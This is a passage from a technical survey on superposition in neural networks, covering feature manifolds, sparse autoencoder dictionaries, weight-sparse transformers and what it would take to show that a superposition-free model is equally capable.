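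Their network for records of common words did something similar with the names of the months. January appears near February and December in text more often than near August. In the two dimensions where they vary most, the learned directions of the twelve months form a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder recovered each month with an R² of 0.98. Two coordinates could hardly be enough for this unless the month words nearly always occurred in fixed combinations, so the directions must spread over more than these two dimensions. The months satisfy both clauses of the definition, and their superposition-free counterpart has twelve neurons.

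Prieto and colleagues do not attribute every circle to correlation. They distinguish presence-coding features, such as "this word is *January*", from value-coding features, which are numbers that the network needs for a calculation. They trained a network to say in which direction one American city lies from another. No pair of cities appeared twice, so correlations could not have produced a map, but the network still learned the cities' coordinates. A linear probe placed cities it had not seen with an R² of 0.98. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% when they kept only the dimensions that hold the coordinates, and to 22.4% when they removed those dimensions instead. A network trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic on a clock face, gave similar results with a circle.

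On this account, a value-coded circle consists of two one-dimensional features, the sine and the cosine of an angle. Engels and colleagues would call the pair a single irreducible feature, because the sine and cosine are not independent. The superposition-free counterpart has two neurons either way, so this difference doesn't affect the target. But the target depends heavily on whether the circle is value-coded or consists of twelve correlated features, one for each month.

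Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the structure matches the pattern in which the features are active together. This works in their toy networks, but it is less decisive for days and months in a language model. The words for neighbouring months co-occur in the training text, and calendar arithmetic requires the same cyclic order, so both explanations predict the same match. A more telling experiment would change one of the two causes, or the space available:

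| Change | If the months are correlated features | If the circle is value-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Train wider layers on the same text | The circle opens up and each month gets its own direction | The circle stays in its plane |
| Edit the text so that all pairs of months co-occur equally often, but keep the calendar questions | The circle disappears | The circle remains |

The width experiment is also relevant to the definition of a feature as anything a sufficiently large network would represent with its own neuron. If the months separated in wide enough networks, they would count as twelve features under that definition, however a narrow network represents them.

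A null result would be harder to interpret. In the word network, the months separated at a smaller width than the Roman numerals, which stayed in an ordered arrangement, so a group that has not separated may only need a wider network. Penalising large weights also brought back clusters of related words in a network wide enough to have mostly lost them. A circle that survives in a wider language model could therefore still be a superposition of months. Prieto and colleagues leave distinguishing the two explanations in real models to future work.

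Of the three models, GPT-2 fits the correlation account best. Correlations in text can explain why it has circles that are useless for calendar questions, while the value-code account requires some calculation that uses them. For Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the evidence leans towards a value code, because two dimensions accounted for nearly the whole effect.

### A curve for counting characters

Counting is a clearer example of the difficulty with continuous values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. To do this well, the model has to track the number of characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. When they wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters,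 the model predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95% of the variance. A curve or surface like this, along which a continuous quantity varies, is called a feature manifold. A linear probe can still read the character count from the activations with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe does not show that a feature lies along a single direction.

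The curvature helps the model detect the end of a line, which requires comparing the current character count with the line width. If the model stored both along a straight line, their inner product would keep growing with the count and would not peak when the count reached the width. On a suitably curved path, the inner product is largest when the two points match. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, that rotate one curve to line up with the other at a chosen offset, so that the inner product is large when a certain number of characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of how many characters remain.

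They also tested the curve by intervention. Removing its subspace from an early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average activation for the true count with the average for another count, within the six dimensions, changed where the model broke the line. These results are better evidence that the model uses the curve than the curve's shape alone.

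But the same curve supports several feature lists. From a dictionary of ten million latents, Gurnee and colleagues picked out ten that respond to overlapping ranges of the count, such as 35–55 and 45–65, with wider ranges at higher counts. Two or three of them are active at a time, and combinations of them trace the whole curve closely. The researchers also trained 150 probes, one for each exact count. A superposition-free counterpart could therefore have

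- one neuron, if the count is a single number,
- six, if the feature is the six-dimensional subspace,
- ten, if each latent is a feature, or
- 150, if each exact count is a feature.

At a tight tolerance, the recoverability clause rules out some of these options. The probes had a typical error of about five characters, so decoders like them can't reliably tell a count of 42 from a count of 43, and a list of 150 exact detectors would fail. But above that limit, detectors can cover ranges of any width, and nothing in the clause picks out ten. Olah makes the general point in the Anthropic note that each point on a manifold defines a direction with a fixed meaning, but no set of these directions is privileged, and counting them all as features would give infinitely many.

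The best argument for ten is that the same family of latents recurred in dictionaries of different sizes, which is why Gurnee and colleagues say the latents cover the curve in a canonical way. Some of the latents split further by line width. A follow-up on open models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also reports latents that respond to limited ranges of position. But this similarity, like agreement between training runs, could come from the training objective that the dictionaries share.

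Gurnee and colleagues treat the discrete latents and the curve as two equivalent descriptions of one object, each useful for different purposes. That is reasonable for explaining the model's behaviour, but the two descriptions give different widths for the superposition-free counterpart.

### Latents spread over a curve

The difficulty also affects which latents a larger dictionary learns. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a dictionary can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and all of them are active for every point. In shattering, each latent responds to its own region, like the ten latents for character counts but with almost no overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant latents respond to overlapping regions, and no small group represents the whole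 manifold.

They first trained dictionaries on artificial data made from 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions. The dictionaries captured the manifolds best when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, the manifolds shattered, and with more, the latents became redundant.

They then trained five designs of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and examined manifolds for concepts such as age, temperature, colour and the days of the week. For each manifold they added latents one at a time and measured how well these reconstructed it. Accuracy levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace, which is dilution. On the manifold for calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which became active every ten years.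 On the manifold for days of the week, different designs divided the plane between their latents in different shapes.

The number of latents that respond to the same manifold depends on the autoencoder's design and settings. Manifolds may also explain part of the instability between training runs. A circle can be divided into arcs starting from any angle, so two runs can cover the same circle with different latents. The unstable latents that lie in a shared region of GPT-2's activation space would be consistent with this explanation.

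For three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature), Bhalla and colleagues found that grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed to put latents from the same manifold together. Measures of which latents are active together did much better. The search by Engels and colleagues was based on directions, so it may have missed many manifolds, which weakens any inference from the few it found.

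In the worst case, a single manifold could take up most of a dictionary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points of a plain circle. They found that the loss kept falling slightly as more latents covered the circle, each active on a smaller arc, until it levelled off at dozens of latents. An autoencoder might therefore lower its loss more by dividing a common manifold further than by learning a rare feature.

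Their model of this choice assumes that each latent serves one feature and that the features' subspaces are at right angles. The frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size D. If β is smaller, it grows only as

D^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where just the most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only three million features.

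It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave like this, and Michaud and colleagues say they do not resolve the question. The main reason for doubt is that their plain circle had points at only one distance from the origin. When the feature's intensity also varied, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, or about four for a circle, because a latent can only be positive and each axis needs one latent in each direction. The days, months and years in GPT-2 vary in intensity, so this milder case is probably closer to reality. The dilution in Llama 3.1 8B shows that real dictionaries use more latents than the minimum, but not that a few manifolds take up most of a dictionary.

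### Superposition between subspaces

The obvious repair is to define superposition between subspaces instead of directions. Elhage and colleagues never published their promised appendix on multidimensional features, according to a note by Olah. The note replaces their definition of a linear representation with two requirements, that features combine by addition and that scaling corresponds to a feature's intensity. A point therefore moves straight out from the origin as the feature gets stronger and sideways as its meaning changes. Olah writes that addition works if each feature's manifold is orthogonal, or almost orthogonal, to all other features, though this condition is not strictly necessary.

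Engels and colleagues make "almost orthogonal" precise by calling two subspaces δ-orthogonal if no unit vector in one has an inner product larger than δ, in absolute value, with any unit vector in the other. Under their revised superposition hypothesis, activations are sums of many sparse, irreducible features in subspaces that are pairwise δ-orthogonal. Bhalla and colleagues state that overlap is unavoidable when the subspaces' dimensions add up to more than the layer's.

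These pieces give a definition of the target. If feature i occupies a subspace of dimension kᵢ, a layer is free of superposition when every subspace is orthogonal to every other. This requires

k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ ≤ m.

The superposition-free counterpart must be as wide as the sum of its features' dimensions. If every feature has one dimension, that sum is n, and the condition is the earlier one, that n be no larger than m. A circle for days and a circle for months each have two dimensions, so together they need four neurons. In a layer with three, the two planes must share a line, and a day and a month are indistinguishable along that line.

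If the feature list includes "day of the week" as one feature, the subspace definition clearly implies that the seven-day layer has no superposition and that its superposition-free counterpart has two neurons. But the list could instead include the seven days as separate features, and the definition then gives the original answer of seven neurons.

The irreducibility test is meant to prevent such choices, and it does rule out calling the whole layer a single m-dimensional feature, provided that the layer divides into independent parts. But its result depends on the data. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent for places scattered over a square, but strongly dependent for towns along a diagonal coast. The width is the same in both cases, because two orthogonal directions need two neurons whether they form one feature or two. The width does change when several overlapping directions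 share a plane, as in the original dispute over whether to count seven features or one.

The dimension of a subspace can also be uncertain. GPT-2's representations of the days of the week vary mostly along an intensity direction and form a circle in the next two dimensions, so the shape is closer to a cone and needs three neurons, not two. Gurnee and colleagues used six dimensions for the character count because these hold 95% of the variance in the averaged activations. A cut-off at 90% or 99% could give a different number. Olah warns against treating the remaining variance as noise, since the model may need it to distinguish nearby points on a manifold.

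Finally, the subspace definition does not account for interference within a feature. Gurnee and colleagues found that as two character counts move apart, the similarity between their directions falls below zero and then rises above it again. They reproduced this pattern by taking 150 unit vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, and compressing them into five dimensions. These ripples are part of the curve's shape if the counts are treated as a manifold, but interference from superposition if they are treated as discrete latents. Under the subspace definition, a layer could count as superposition-free by keeping the curve's subspace orthogonal to everything else, even if the ripples remained.

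A wider layer could represent the same count in more dimensions and reduce the ripples. It would also be free of superposition under the subspace definition, but it could distinguish nearby counts more reliably and might break lines more accurately. The definition therefore allows superposition-free counterparts that have the same features but different widths, and these need not perform equally well.

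## What "equal capability" has meant in attempts to build such models

A settled list of features would fix the width of a superposition-free model, but it would not determine when that model is as capable as the original. Researchers usually measure capability by loss, the average error on the training task. A bigger model can nearly always reach a lower loss, so equal loss means little until we know what else the two models have in common, such as the number of neurons, weights or nonzero weights, the compute used per input, or the amount of training data.

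The choice can reverse the comparison. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons stores 8,000 features, with 80 present on a typical input, and passes its activations to a second layer of the same kind. The superposition-free counterpart has 8,000 neurons in each layer.

| Resource | Original | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Weights between the layers | 1 million | 64 million |
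| Nonzero weights, if the counterpart keeps 1 in 64 | 1 million | 1 million |
| Multiplications per input, if every weight costs one | 1 million | 64 million |
| Multiplications per input, if inactive neurons cost nothing | 1 million | 640,000 |

The last row assumes that every input activates all 1,000 of the original's neurons but only 80 of the counterpart's. Depending on the row, the counterpart needs 64 times as many resources as the original or about a third fewer. The table doesn't show whether a network that keeps only 1 in 64 of its weights could do the same job.

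### If only active neurons cost compute

Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to help a great deal when the number of neurons is fixed, and think a network in superposition probably performs as well as a monosemantic one several times as wide. But they see the amount of computation as the real constraint, and in most architectures that rises with the number of neurons, because the network computes every neuron for every input.

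Mixture-of-experts models loosen this connection by grouping their neurons into blocks, called experts, and running only some of the blocks on each input. Neurons that deal with German, for example, don't need to run on French text. If one block in k runs at a time, the model can have k times as many neurons for about the same number of operations.

Elhage and colleagues then consider the extreme case, which they call too optimistic, where a model performs operations only for active neurons. Splitting a polysemantic neuron into a separate neuron for each of its features would then require no extra operations, except on inputs where the features would have interfered with each other.

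In the triangle of languages, for example, if French, German and Spanish each occur on 1% of inputs, the two neurons that store them in superposition are active a total of 0.05 times per input on average, because German and Spanish each activate both neurons. Three dedicated neurons are active a total of 0.03 times. Neither layer makes errors, so the one without superposition does the same work with 40% less activity.

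The one-neuron example is closer. At p = 0.01, the shared neuron is active on 1.98% of inputs, while two dedicated neurons are active a total of 0.02 times per input. Sharing reduces activity by 1% but causes an error on inputs where both features are present. Each activation removes the same amount of error in both networks, so they tie on this measure. In preliminary comparisons of loss reduction per activation, Elhage and colleagues found that superposition did not seem optimal, although in the limit it became as good as dedicated dimensions.

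"Toy Models of Superposition" concludes that superposition and mixture-of-experts models both exploit the fact that neurons are active more often than features occur. A mixture-of-experts model should therefore have less superposition than an ordinary one. The paper also suggests that superposition in ordinary models might explain why mixture-of-experts models had not been more effective.

This prediction is about how much superposition there is and does not imply that it disappears. Real mixture-of-experts models are far from the extreme case. A block of 100 neurons takes 100 neurons' worth of operations even if only one of its features is present, so reducing computation depends on putting features that occur together in the same block. Elhage and colleagues use these models only to show that competitive superposition-free models remain plausible, and are not sure that this is the right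 design.

### How much m neurons can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a theoretical relationship between the number of neurons in a network and the number of features it can compute. In its main task, each output feature is present exactly when two particular input features are. For example, "blue square" is present when "blue" and "square" both are. Features are binary, and only a few input features are present at a time.

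A superposition-free network with one neuron per output needs n neurons to compute n outputs. Adler and Shavit prove that a network in superposition needs at least on the order of √(n log n) neurons, and they construct an error-free one with on the order of √n × log n. The lower bound implies that m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m output features, although a layer of m neurons could store exponentially many features.

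The lower bound comes from counting the orders in which a single architecture must be able to produce the n outputs. There are n! orders, and the weights determine which one the network produces, so they must carry at least log₂(n!) bits. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits. If the network has one m × m matrix of 8-bit weights, m must be at least about 1,520.

The same count can be made for the superposition-free network. Each output neuron adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it has two nonzero weights, both equal to 1. Only the positions of those weights vary from neuron to neuron. With 2,000 input features, which form almost two million pairs, each position takes about 11 bits to specify, for a total of about 22 million bits.

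That is only about 19% above the minimum. In this task, superposition greatly reduces the number of neurons but reduces the information in the weights by almost nothing. It may even require more nonzero weights, because the superposition-free network needs two million of them, while Adler and Shavit's construction uses on the order of n log² n parameters. They conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of how many features a network computes.

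Shi and colleagues point out that Adler and Shavit's lower bound applies to an architecture that has to handle every task in a family, and that a network specialised for one task could be far smaller. Adler and Shavit read the bound as a limit on how far a model can be compressed or distilled, but it limits only models whose task is as varied as the family.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy network for pairwise tasks like these. The network has plenty of parameters and few neurons, so it does not come near the theoretical limits. The paper takes the gap between storing and computing as a sign that models face strong pressure to compress computation into as few neurons as possible. That pressure exists only where neurons are the scarce resource, as they are in the paper's own set-up.

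### Loss against width and training time

Elhage and colleagues explain that they could not measure the benefit of superposition by comparing the losses of absolute-value networks that used it to different degrees. They increased superposition by making the features sparser, which also changed the task, so the losses measured performance on different problems.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) avoid this by keeping the data fixed and changing the training procedure. They use nearly the same toy model, with up to 10,240 features, some much more common than others. They vary weight decay, which normally shrinks every weight a little at each training step. With strong decay, the network represents roughly as many features as it has dimensions and ignores the rest. With negative decay, which pulls every feature's vector towards length 1, the network represents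 nearly all the features, and their directions overlap.

With little superposition, almost all the loss comes from the features the network ignores. Because feature values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, their mean square is 4/3, and the loss is close to 4/3 times the summed frequency of the ignored features. With strong superposition, the network ignores almost no features, and the loss comes from interference. The squared overlap between random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, and the loss also falls roughly as 1/m. At equal width, the networks with more superposition had lower loss.

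The difference grows as the networks get wider. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^(−1.2). In the ideal case without superposition, the loss falls with width m as m^(−0.2), so halving it takes a network 32 times as wide. With strong superposition, doubling the width halves the loss.

But this comparison holds width fixed, and superposition reduces the width a network needs. The toy network only has to store its inputs and return them, so a layer of 10,240 neurons with one nonzero weight each would store all 10,240 features without error. A strongly superposed layer of 100 neurons needs about a million weights for the same features and still makes errors. If the limit were on nonzero weights instead of width, the superposition-free network would perform much better.

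Liu and colleagues also compared the toy model with four families of open language models and concluded that the language models are in strong superposition. Shi and colleagues report that the fitted loss falls as width to the power of −0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's −1. The survey points out that the comparison treats tokens as the features and examines only the matrix that turns the last activations into predictions, so it does not identify what makes the loss fall in the rest of the network. Estimating how much a superposition-free language model would lose at the same width would require evidence about those other layers.

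Models can also be compared after equal training time. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained small "student" networks to copy a fixed "teacher" that rescales each of 1,024 features. One student had 1,024 dimensions and no superposition. Others had to fit the features into fewer dimensions, for example 512.

The student without superposition learned the features one after another, starting with the most common. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.1) and the teacher treats all features alike, this student's loss falls as t^(−0.09), where t is training time. Students with superposition learned all the features in parallel, and in the middle of training their loss fell roughly as 1/t. At these rates, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times as much training without superposition and twice as much with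 it. Later in training, the students with superposition stop improving because they are too narrow to do better, while the wider student without superposition can eventually copy the teacher exactly.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of superposition, though, because the superposed students also had a trainable constant and a ReLU at the output, and the other student had neither. Chen and colleagues say that the 1/t behaviour appears only with the ReLU and the constant. Measuring how much of the speed comes from superposition itself would require a student without superposition but with the same output step.

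### Which errors count

The loss function can determine whether a network without superposition performs as well as one with it, even when the task and the number of neurons are the same. Shi and colleagues describe a sequence of experiments that shows this. In the first, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to output the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. It had a lower loss than a network that computes 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that their network computed more functions than it had neurons.

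Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a detail of the set-up. The network received its inputs through a fixed random embedding that slightly mixed the features, so its training target also contained some of this mixing. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Their curves come from single training runs, and they did not fully explain the mechanism, but the result still shows that lower loss alone is weak evidence of computation in superposition.

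Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the mixing and varied the loss function. With the usual squared error, the network again served half the features and dropped the rest. With errors raised to any power from 2.5 to 8, it spread the error almost evenly over all 100 features. They examined the fourth-power solution and found that each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served ten to twelve features.

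Raising errors to a higher power favours spreading them across features, which is what sharing neurons does. An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another has the same sum of squares as an error of 0.71 on both, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. At 50 neurons, a network without superposition is as good as any that training can find under squared error, but it is worse than one with superposition under the fourth power. Squared error did not produce sharing on this task, but Shi and colleagues do not generalise from that result, because squared error does produce sharing when a toy network only has to store features.

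Models with the same average loss can also perform differently on unusual inputs. In a network with superposition, each output depends a little on many other features, so an adversary can change many inputs slightly and add up their interference. Elhage and colleagues measured how much small adversarial changes hurt their toy networks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. A superposition-free model could therefore match another model's average loss but perform considerably better under attack.

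"Toy Models of Superposition" also reports training the networks on adversarial attacks to remove the superposition. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks 80% as large as the input. The paper leaves open how much of real networks' vulnerability to such attacks comes from superposition, and other explanations exist that do not involve it.

### Early attempts to make activations sparser

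Training settles at a level of superposition where a small change in either direction hardly affects the loss. Elhage and colleagues infer that one should be able to reduce superposition a little without hurting performance. This argument applies only near that level, so it gives no reason to think that one could remove all superposition without hurting performance.

The best-known early attempt is *Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper by a team at Anthropic, also led by Elhage. The team replaced the usual activation function in language models, a ReLU or something similar, with one that multiplies a layer's list of values by the softmax of the same list. The softmax turns the values into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. A neuron far above the others keeps most of its value, and the rest shrink towards zero. This encourages the network to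 give a feature its own neuron.

The models performed about as well as ordinary ones, and in blinded tests the share of neurons that a person could quickly and clearly explain rose from 35% to 60%. The gain was smaller in the largest models. The paper did not claim to have removed superposition, and it reported evidence that some of it had become harder to see.

To keep performance up, the team had added a layer normalisation after the new activation function. It subtracts the average of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. A feature might be spread over four neurons with the values (1, −1, 1, −1). The softmax step reduces these to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), which looks like weak activity. The layer normalisation then subtracts the average, 0.19, divides by 0.25, and returns exactly (1, −1, 1, −1). The feature survives, but a researcher who looks only at strongly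 active neurons will miss it. A model can therefore have equal loss even if superposition has only moved into the small activations.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, matched the loss more strictly, in small networks with known features. They found that training can end in several solutions with about the same loss, some much more monosemantic than others, and that neurons in the more monosemantic ones had moderately negative biases (constants added to their inputs). Steering training towards these solutions made networks more monosemantic without raising the loss. Giving a layer more neurons also made it more monosemantic but required more computation.

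This shows that, at least in toy models, the loss does not determine how polysemantic the neurons are. But a superposition-free model needs more than monosemantic neurons, and some polysemantic neurons remained. The additional monosemanticity in the second finding also came from wider layers, so it required more neurons.

Bricken and colleagues weakened the case for forbidding superposition with a four-feature example in which a neuron that fired for two features did better than one that fired for a single feature. The example used cross-entropy loss, which language models use for predicting the next word. With squared error, both neurons would have a loss of exactly 1/2. The two-feature neuron's advantage therefore comes from the loss function, and forbidding superposition does not remove it.

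A second clean neuron, for another of the four features, would lower the cross-entropy to 0.35, half that of the mixed neuron. The clean design therefore needs one more neuron to do better than the mixed one, and does worse with the same number. Counterexamples like this persuaded Bricken and colleagues that encouraging sparse activations would not be enough to prevent polysemantic neurons, so they turned to dictionary learning.

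### Weight-sparse transformers

A more recent attempt focuses on making the weights sparse rather than the activations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformer language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each location. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few others, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

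"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" measures success by the size of the circuit behind a simple behaviour, and does not claim that its models are free of superposition. It uses 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest set of nodes (neurons or individual channels) that still performed well when every other node was fixed at its average activation.

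"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" compared sparse and dense models with similar loss on the training text. At any given level of task performance, the sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of the dense models' circuits. The sparse circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and used 9 of the 41 connections between its main components and the whole network. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another tells single from double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

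Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models token by token. The losses correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starts. Sparse and dense models therefore seem to do well and badly on the same tokens, which is better evidence of equal capability than a matching average loss alone.

Researchers found that a sparse model determines how many brackets to close by averaging a signal over the text so far, which means that a long list should dilute the signal. Long lists did cause the model to make mistakes, and they had the same effect on dense models of similar capability. Understanding the sparse model therefore helped to predict the behavior of dense ones.

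According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run. Much of this is due to hardware, because graphics processors get their speed from multiplying large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. On one widely used chip, the units built for such blocks provide about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip provides about 60 trillion.

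Gao and colleagues discuss several ways to narrow the gap, but they do not expect it to close. A chip that sends each weight individually to the right place needs extra wiring and space, so it cannot be as dense as a chip built for blocks. In the extreme case described by Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, anything inactive requires no computation. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. They hope instead to build a series of interpretable models to study, up to about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

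Two models with the same number of nonzero weights can still differ in how much information those weights carry, because their positions carry information as well as their values. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, specifying the positions takes about 11 bits per nonzero weight, and at 1 in 10 it takes less than 5. This is one reason Gao and colleagues could improve capability and interpretability together by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. When they kept the total size fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits but a higher loss.

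The model also has a deliberately dense table that predicts the next token from the current one. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. The researchers consider it easy to understand, and it improves the loss because the sparse weights don't have to memorise common token pairs. Keeping the table dense is sensible for interpretability, but it makes nonzero weight counts harder to compare across models.

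They also tried to connect sparse models to existing dense ones by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's "single or double quotation mark" channel and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. This is preliminary evidence that the two models represent some of the same things, even though the sparse one takes far more compute to run.

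### Whether the small circuits describe the model

The 16-fold difference compares circuits found by pruning, so it is evidence about the models only to the extent that those circuits reflect what the models do. Gao and colleagues checked that removing a circuit's nodes badly damages performance on its task, but they acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. To pass it, one must be able to replace every supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on random text without hurting performance, which is harder than holding each node at its average.

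A later replication on simple English stories gives stronger reasons for doubt. Sparse models again had smaller circuits than dense ones on two tasks, with a weaker advantage on a third. But the same pruning procedure also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit reached over 95% accuracy with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

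The pruned circuits also behaved differently from the models they came from. In one task, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in a sentence with two names. The pruning used only sentences whose names had different genders. On sentences whose names had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were wrong almost every time. Some nodes also responded to different things before and after pruning. One reason may be that pruning can remove nodes whose effects cancel out, leaving a small circuit that gets the right answer in a way the full model does not.

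These results count against the pruning procedure but leave open whether training with sparse weights reduces superposition. The procedure might make circuits look smaller than they are in both kinds of model, and the replication doesn't show whether the ratio of 16 would hold under a better procedure. Circuit size is also only indirect evidence of superposition. A dense model might need larger circuits because its features overlap, or because it spreads the same computation over redundant parts.

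Gao and colleagues got more direct evidence by checking what single nodes in the string-closing circuit responded to across the full range of training text. Some responded to exactly one thing and others did not. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, although much less than in dense models. By this test, the weight-sparse models have less superposition than dense models but are not superposition-free.

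They suggest two explanations for the remaining superposition. A small amount of superposition among a few nodes may be an advantage that training will always find. In that case, sparse weights alone would not produce a superposition-free model at the lowest loss a given budget allows. Or the models may not yet be wide enough to give the features room, since their layers have thousands of neurons while sparse autoencoders trained on large models have millions of latents.

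The second explanation fits the finding that larger models with the same number of nonzero weights had a lower loss and smaller circuits. Testing it would take much wider models, but the 2026 conference version of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still describes scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, while keeping the models interpretable, as a challenge. Mixture-of-experts designs might help with both problems. Gao and colleagues expect that a model that uses only some of its weights on each input could have more nonzero weights in total without returning to computing in superposition.

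## What test would settle the question

Suppose a team announces a language model that has no superposition and is as capable as an ordinary model. Nobody could confirm or refute the claim without knowing exactly what the team means. The arguments so far suggest that the team would have to state five things before training, so that the results can't influence the choices.

| What the team has to state | Illustrative choice | Where the requirement comes from |
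|---|---|---|
| The feature list, or the rule that produces it | Every direction that a stated procedure finds in the ordinary model | Inference from the layers that fit several lists |
| The decoder class and the tolerance | ReLU readout, R² of at least 0.95 | Shi and colleagues |
| The distribution of inputs | The training text | Shi and colleagues |
| The resource that both models get in equal amounts | Nonzero weights | Shi and colleagues |
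| The capability | Average loss, and accuracy on rare facts | Shi and colleagues for naming a measure; the separate test of rare facts is an inference |

Shi and colleagues ask anyone who claims a benefit from superposition to specify the performance measure, the limited resource, the feature distribution, the tolerance and the decoder. Anyone who claims the opposite, that a model can do without superposition at no disadvantage, should specify them too. Shi and colleagues don't ask for a list of features because their definitions assume the features have already been specified.

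Testing a trained model also requires a tolerance for overlap, which is another inference. The first clause of the definition counts any non-zero inner product, and estimated directions are never exactly at right angles. Taken literally, the definition would put almost every real model in superposition because of measurement error alone. The team might, for example, ignore inner products below 0.01.

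### The rule that produces the list

For a language model, the team can't write the list down, so it must instead state a rule that specifies the dictionary size, the sparsity and the training objective, among other things. The objective alone can greatly change the count. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Braun and colleagues on the direction along which one layer's activations varied most. An autoencoder trained to reconstruct the activations used 593 latents for this direction, although replacing its values with those from other inputs hardly changed the model's output, except at the first token. An autoencoder trained to preserve the output used two latents for it, but dictionaries trained only on the output vary from seed to seed.

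Knowing the right number of features doesn't remove the need for a rule. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four known features, and it still got two of them wrong.

The team should use the rule to identify features in the ordinary model and then look for the same features in the new one. If the team ran the rule separately on each model, the new model could appear free of superposition only because the rule had missed its overlapping features.

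### Rare knowledge

Two models can have nearly the same average loss even if one knows far fewer facts. Suppose a thousand facts each matter for one token in a million. On those tokens, the ordinary model has a loss of 1, and the new model, which has learned none of the facts, has a loss of 10. The difference in average loss is 1,000 × 9 / 1,000,000 = 0.009. If the team treats models as equally capable when their average losses differ by less than 0.01, the new model passes.

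Testing rare facts separately matters more for superposition than for most comparisons, because the toy networks put their least important features into superposition first. A model is therefore most likely to lose rare facts when training discourages overlap. The team has to group these facts by how often they occur in the training text.

### Measuring how much superposition is left

The team also needs a measure of superposition. The four main candidates each require different information as input. The table applies them to the six-neuron layer of coloured shapes, which has six features on one list and nine on another.

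| Measure | What someone must supply | Six-item list | Nine-item list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature capacity | All the feature directions | 1 per feature: no superposition | ½ per feature: superposition |
| Effective feature count | A dictionary and its sparsity setting | 6, or 1 per neuron | 9, or 1.5 per neuron |
| Description length | A precision and a coding scheme | 288 bits for the directions | 432 bits for the directions |
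| Circuit size | Tasks, a target loss and a pruning method | The same for both lists | The same for both lists |

**Feature capacity.** Shi and colleagues describe this measure, which Scherlis and colleagues proposed in 2022. For feature i it is

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

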